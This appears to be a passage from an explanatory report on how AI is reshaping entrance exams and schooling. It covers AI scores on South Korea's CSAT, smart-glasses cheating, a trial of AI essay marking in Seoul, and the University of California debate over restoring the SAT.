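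The ministry's English programme shows why some teachers want more AI. The ministry plans to fund about 200 model schools because pupils have very few chances to speak English and often little motivation to learn it. If 35 pupils take equal turns talking to the teacher, each gets less than a minute and a half of a 50-minute lesson. With a chatbot, all 35 can talk at once, and nobody else hears their mistakes.

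Published arguments by Japanese teachers for less AI in class are harder to find. The teacher who told *Career Guidance* that marking written homework was starting to seem pointless was worried about AI's effects but did not ask for a ban. Nikkei reported in 2026 that Norway had gone further and banned generative AI in elementary schools. The Turkish results would support a teacher who wanted to keep ordinary chatbots out of mathematics practice, and the planned AI guidelines may give such a teacher official backing.

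A ban in class, though, would affect only a small part of pupils' use of AI. In Benesse's survey, 25 percent of pupils in the last year of junior high said they often or sometimes used it at school, while 41 percent studied with it elsewhere. A teacher can watch pupils use a chatbot in class and step in when they start to copy, but there is usually nobody to do that at home.

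## June to December 2026: exam reform in South Korea and the return of tests in the United States

Two ideas in the Japanese debate can be compared with developments in other countries. South Korea is considering written answers for its national entrance exam, a change Japan planned for its own exam but dropped in 2019. The University of California has admitted students without test scores since 2021, and in 2026 about 3,000 of its current and former professors asked for tests to return. People in both countries cited AI as a reason, though they wanted opposite changes.

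### The Korean exam and last year's models

South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) resembles the Common Test in size and format. The November 2025 exam had 554,174 candidates. Most questions are multiple choice with five options, but nine in mathematics ask for a whole number. In most subjects, the top 4 percent receive the best grade, about the same share as the Common Test's top band.

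Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, tested 24 models on the exam's 46 mathematics questions. The team, from Chungnam National University, transcribed the exam within two hours of its release and used only models already available, so none could have trained on the questions. GPT-5 Codex, an OpenAI model designed for programming, answered all 46 questions correctly from Korean text in 72 minutes. Human candidates have 100 minutes to answer 30 of the questions.

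Standard GPT-5 missed two questions under the same conditions but got full marks on its highest reasoning setting. The small model gpt-oss-20B, which anyone can download, also missed only two, at a cost of one cent. Pyeon and colleagues present these scores as marks out of 100, but they seem to be percentages of questions answered correctly, because both models that missed two questions scored 95.7, and 44 out of 46 is 95.7%.

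The models also tended to do worse on questions that the exam's writers expected people to find hard. On average they scored between 93 and 97 percent on questions worth two or three marks and 71 percent on those worth four. The comparison is rough because it sorts the questions into only three levels of difficulty.

Electronic Times, a South Korean technology newspaper, reported the Chungnam result on 18 November 2026, the day before the next CSAT, under a headline calling for a complete overhaul of exams on which AI gets full marks. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had already gone further in September, scoring 450 out of 450 across eight subjects of the 2025 exam, according to The Korea Times' *GPT-6 Astra aces Korean college entrance exam* (2026). By then, however, the answers had been public for ten months.

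### The commission's plan and the president's call

The push to change the CSAT began before the Japanese scores came out. At a ministry briefing in December 2025, President Lee Jae Myung criticised multiple-choice questions and mentioned that some countries choose among qualified applicants by lottery, Segye Ilbo reported. Jung Geun-sik, Seoul's education superintendent, had recently proposed adding written answers from the 2033 academic year and abolishing the exam by 2040.

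On 5 August 2026, the National Education Commission, which plans long-term education policy, told Lee that it was considering written and essay questions from 2033, for pupils now in sixth grade, and absolute grading in every subject. Under absolute grading, everyone above a fixed mark receives the same grade. The CSAT already grades English, Korean history, second foreign languages and classical Chinese this way, according to the Korea Herald's *Suneung could get essays, absolute grading in AI era*.

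Officials hope that absolute grading will make pupils compete less. It would need an exam of nearly constant difficulty. With a fixed cut-off, Japan's informatics paper would have given far fewer candidates the top grade in 2026 than in 2025. Absolute grading would also leave many candidates tied. If 40,000 people earned top grades and the most popular courses had 10,000 places, universities would have to choose among them in some other way, and pupils would compete on that instead.

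The main argument for written questions is that they would change how schools teach. Cha Jeong-in, who chairs the commission, argues that pupils now only choose between answers that somebody else wrote, and that schools will change if the CSAT does. The education minister, Choi Kyo-jin, agreed, saying that elementary and junior-high schools had moved towards letting pupils work out problems for themselves, but that high schools went back to the old methods because of university entrance. Lee supported the plan but said that no previous government had won praise for changing admissions, according to the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun.

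The commission meant to publish a draft in October and settle the plan in March 2027. At a parliamentary hearing on 7 October, Cha said its members were discussing whether to delay the draft.

Lee called for a swift overhaul for a different reason. On 20 November, the day after the CSAT, Lee told senior aides to redesign the country's national exams "from A to Z" because the usual methods could no longer stop people from cheating with AI. The government had sent three emergency text messages about cheating, but some candidates still broke the rules. OhmyNews' *이 대통령 "국가시험제도, A부터 Z까지 신속 개편"* reports that Lee asked for better detection technology, closer supervision and harsher penalties. These measures don't require different questions, but Lee's call also gave new momentum to the plan for written answers.

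### Cheating on essays

Written answers would do little to solve the problem Lee described. *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny* (Jung Da-hyun, 2026) reports that students used AI-powered smart glasses that October in essay exams at Yonsei University and the University of Seoul. Moon Hyung-nam, who heads the Korea AI Education Association, pointed out that a chatbot can write an essay as well as answer a multiple-choice question. Invigilators have more time to notice a student copying an essay than a multiple-choice answer, but this is only a small advantage.

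Supervision has become stricter in response. At the November CSAT, wearing smart glasses counted as using them, and offenders risked losing their results and being banned for up to ten years. Kyung Hee University gave applicants disposable aprons to wear during its essay exam.

### Who would mark the answers

Teachers are more worried about marking. In September, a teachers' union surveyed 2,427 middle and high school teachers. The Korea Times' *7 in 10 teachers oppose CSAT essay questions over grading disputes* (2026) reports that 73.5 percent opposed written and essay questions in the CSAT and 1.8 percent supported them outright. Another 16.7 percent wanted them only after enough preparation, and 6.5 percent only in some subjects. Teachers with strong views may have been more likely to reply, but that alone probably doesn't explain such wide opposition.

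The most common reason, given by 38.5 percent, was the burden of handling complaints, while 35.6 percent doubted that markers could be objective and consistent. The union also collected cases from schools, including a parent who demanded full marks for an English answer, citing an email from an American professor, and a dispute over partial credit on another English test that ended in a lawsuit. Some teachers had responded by setting easy questions with only one possible answer. If the CSAT's question-setters did the same, its written questions would test little more than the current questions do.

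Marking short answers by hand seems feasible, although Song Ki-chang, an emeritus professor at Sookmyung Women's University, thinks that hand-marking so many answers would be virtually impossible. If 500,000 candidates each wrote five answers in one subject, and two people each spent two minutes marking every answer, the work would take about 167,000 hours. About 1,040 markers could finish it in 20 eight-hour days. Getting them all to apply the same standard would be much harder, and this was one of the obstacles that defeated Japan's plan. *Can Korea make essay-based CSAT grading fair?* uses Japan as a warning for this reason. Oh Se-jung, a former president of Seoul National University, agrees that the multiple-choice exam has outlived its usefulness, but thinks the reform depends on public trust in the marking.

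### The marking trial in Seoul

The commission is considering AI as a way to make marking fairer, and the education ministry plans an AI system to support assessment by 2029. Seoul is already testing a marking tool called Chaeum AI. Teachers at 66 schools used it in 2025, and more than 130 schools are testing it in 2026, according to *AI could shorten CSAT's lifespan* (Jung Min-ho, 2026). The tool suggests a score for each written answer, with an explanation, and the teacher accepts or changes the score.

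Lee Kyu-min, a Yonsei University professor who helped develop the tool, said that AI and human markers agreed about as closely as two trained human markers did, but Lee gave no figure. If two trained markers give the same score to 80 percent of answers, they will agree on all five of a candidate's answers only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That may be acceptable in a class test, which a teacher can discuss with the pupil, but it is a bigger problem in an entrance exam, where one mark can decide whether a candidate gets a place.

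Average agreement can also hide the mistakes that matter most. Song expects AI to reward conventional answers and pupils to learn to write them. If 2 percent of answers were original and correct, and the AI marked all of them wrong, its overall agreement with human markers would fall by at most two percentage points, so it could still look as reliable as a person. To test Song's prediction, researchers would have to collect good but unusual answers and see how the AI marks them.

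The teachers in the trial saw limited benefits. Park So-young, who teaches science, described the AI as an extra pair of eyes and said teachers still had to read answers and discuss difficult ones. Another teacher found it hardest to agree with colleagues on what counted as a "valid" explanation or a "specific" example, which people have to settle before either humans or AI can mark consistently.

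### Private tutoring

Cram schools responded before the commission's draft came out. One reading and writing school in Seoul put more than 1,000 sixth-graders on its waiting list after the August announcement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *As gov't moves to overhaul college admissions process*. In two wealthy districts of the city, the number of Korean-language and essay-writing schools had already grown from 110 to 149 in five years, while the total number of cram schools rose by 2.2 percent.

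When Lee asked whether written questions would create new tutoring, Cha replied that AI marking would accumulate a lot of data from schools, which tutors would struggle to match, and that pupils would only need to read widely. The newspaper columnist Kim Sung-tak found this idealistic, because parents who fear a disadvantage will pay for any course that promises high-scoring answers. If AI marks predictably, as Song expects, tutors will find it easier to teach to the marking. But families already spend heavily on multiple-choice preparation, and nobody yet knows how much of the new spending would replace this.

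### The superintendent's doubts and university exams

At a forum on 24 November, Superintendent Jung Geun-sik said that recent advances in AI and the cheating cases had made even the 2040 date for abolishing the CSAT look optimistic. He wondered whether the exam would still be viable "next year or the year after".

Some educators want to turn the CSAT into a basic qualifying exam and let universities choose students with their own exams. Park Joo-ho, the president of Daelim University, wants the country to decide first whether the CSAT should certify what pupils have learned or determine who gets into university. The National Center's Yamamoto drew the same distinction for Japan in 2020. But university exams would also be vulnerable to AI. The October cases with smart glasses happened in exams that universities ran themselves, and ChatGPT outscored the top applicants on the written exams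 at the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University.

### California's professors ask for tests

American universities usually judge applicants on school grades, essays and activities. Many also used to require the SAT or ACT, privately run tests of mathematics and English that pupils can take more than once. Many dropped the requirement in 2020, when the pandemic closed test centres. That May, the University of California's governing board, the regents, voted to phase the tests out, although the university's academic task force had recommended keeping them. The regents did so mainly because they thought the tests disadvantaged poorer and minority applicants.

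In May 2026, mathematicians at Berkeley led an open letter asking for SAT or ACT mathematics scores from applicants in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They wrote that they had to reteach middle-school mathematics alongside university material. More than 600 faculty members had signed by 27 May, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Citing ‘severe’ math deficits, UC faculty demand a return to SAT tests* (2026). Japan's Nikkei covered the petition in June. By October, this letter and a second one had about 3,000 signatures, equivalent to roughly an eighth of the university's 26,000 faculty, though some signers had already left.

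Svetlana Jitomirskaya and Zvezdelina Stankova, who co-wrote the letter, gave AI as one reason for bringing back tests. In a newspaper article quoted in Reason's *More Than 1,000 UC Professors Want Standardized Tests Back* (2026), they argued that grade inflation had made school records nearly meaningless and that AI could now write application essays. A supervised test would provide a check on both. They wanted it to show whether applicants were ready for the course, and said that a score should not admit or reject anyone automatically.

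Other universities, including Harvard, Brown, Dartmouth, Stanford and Caltech, had already restored tests in 2024 or 2025. Yale, which had also accepted other exams, announced in May 2026 that it would require the SAT or ACT. These universities are still a small minority. According to Inside Higher Ed's *UCSD Can Live Without the SAT* (2026), more than 2,000 American colleges do not require scores.

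The University of California has not yet decided whether to require tests. Its faculty must report on testing by 12 February 2027, and the regents should receive a recommendation by June. Any new requirement would apply to students entering in autumn 2028 at the earliest.

### Unprepared students at San Diego

Much of the petition's evidence comes from the university's San Diego campus. According to UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025), the number of new students whose mathematics was below high-school level rose almost thirtyfold between 2020 and 2025. By 2025, about one in eight new students were below that level, and about one in twelve were below middle-school level.

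The campus's mathematicians later published the yearly figures in UCSD Department of Mathematics' *Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses*.

| Entering in autumn | New students | Placed in courses that reteach school mathematics | Placed in any course below calculus | From schools with many disadvantaged pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,449 | 0.5% | 13.9% | 12.6% |
| 2021 | 7,516 | 2.5% | 20.2% | 11.9% |
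| 2022 | 6,551 | 6.0% | 28.3% | 27.3% |
| 2023 | 6,992 | 7.0% | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| 2024 | 7,319 | 12.5% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| 2025 | 7,799 | 11.8% | 16.5% | 19.9% |

The thirtyfold rise partly reflects a change in how the department sorted students. In 2024, it added a remedial course and placed in it many students who would previously have gone into precalculus. By 2023, before that change, the number in remedial mathematics had grown about fifteenfold, from 32 to 490. The share placed anywhere below calculus doubled by 2022 and has since fallen most of the way back.

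San Diego's fifteenfold rise is still alarming, but the end of the SAT cannot explain all of it. Every University of California campus stopped using test scores at the same time, but mathematics departments at the other campuses said in a survey that the number of students unready for precalculus had only doubled or tripled in five years. San Diego also more than doubled its share of students from disadvantaged schools in 2022, and the pandemic had disrupted everyone's schooling.

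The tests might still have helped the campus see which applicants were ready. In 2024, more than a quarter of the students in the lowest remedial course had a perfect average in high-school mathematics. Among those below middle-school level, 42 percent had completed precalculus or calculus at school. The correlation between students' mathematics grades and their placement was only about 0.25. It would be about 0.46 after correcting for the university's selection of students, assuming that grades vary twice as much among all applicants as among those admitted.

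Critics question how the campus reached its conclusion. According to Bello in *crisis construction*, an earlier group there studied the same rise and recommended no change to admissions. The university's overall results also look better than the petition suggests. The task force warned in 2020 that dropping tests could lower first-year grades and the share of students returning for a second year. *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that both have risen. Grades may have risen because professors marked more generously or students used AI for coursework, but that would not so easily explain why more students stayed.

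### How well tests predict university grades

In *UC and the SAT* (2002), Geiser and Studley examined how well school grades and test scores predicted the first-year grades of almost 78,000 University of California students. School grades explained 15.4 percent of the variation in first-year grades, the main SAT 13.3 percent and the SAT's separate subject tests 16.0 percent. School grades and subject tests together explained 22.2 percent. Once Geiser and Studley allowed for family background, the main SAT added almost nothing to the prediction, while the subject tests predicted as well as before.

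That result matters for Japan because the subject tests, now discontinued, covered what schools taught, as the Common Test does. By 2020, however, the university's task force found that test scores predicted performance better than school grades did. Grade inflation in the years between may be one reason.

The College Board, which owns the SAT, found that school grades and SAT scores predicted first-year college grades about equally well. In its study of about 223,000 students at 171 colleges, Westrick and colleagues (2019) estimated a correlation with first-year grades of 0.53 for school grades, 0.51 for the SAT and 0.61 for both together, after correcting for selection.

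Two other studies seem to contradict each other. Friedman, Sacerdote and Tine (2024) examined a group of highly selective private universities. Students with the maximum SAT score of 1600 earned first-year grades 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than similar students who scored 1200. First-year grades differed by less than 0.1 points between students with high-school averages of 4.0 and 3.2. But Allensworth and Clark (2020) followed 55,084 graduates of Chicago's public schools and found that high-school grades predicted who would finish university about five times as strongly as ACT scores did.

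The results are compatible. Nearly everyone admitted to the most selective universities has excellent grades, so small differences in grades are not very informative there. Chicago's graduates had a much wider range of grades and went to many different universities. Finishing a degree also depends on persistence, which grades reflect better than a test taken in one morning. An admissions test is therefore most useful where applicants' other records are similar.

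### What limits the comparison with Japan

Japan's second-stage exams already include written answers, so reformers can ask for more writing there without anyone having to mark half a million scripts. The Korean objections therefore apply mainly to a new attempt to add written answers to the Common Test. South Korea has not tried written answers in the CSAT either, so the evidence comes from school disputes, university essay exams and a classroom trial.

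The California evidence is of little use for judging Japan's general exams, because their applicants still sit supervised papers in many subjects. It is more relevant to recommendation and comprehensive selection, which often rely on school grades and documents. Even there, the SAT would be a narrow model. Its mathematics section covers only three high-school courses, and a good score would not show that an applicant had learned the history, physics or classical Japanese that the Common Test covers. The American correlations between scores and later grades also come from a system where pupils can retake the test, whereas Japanese candidates get one attempt each January.
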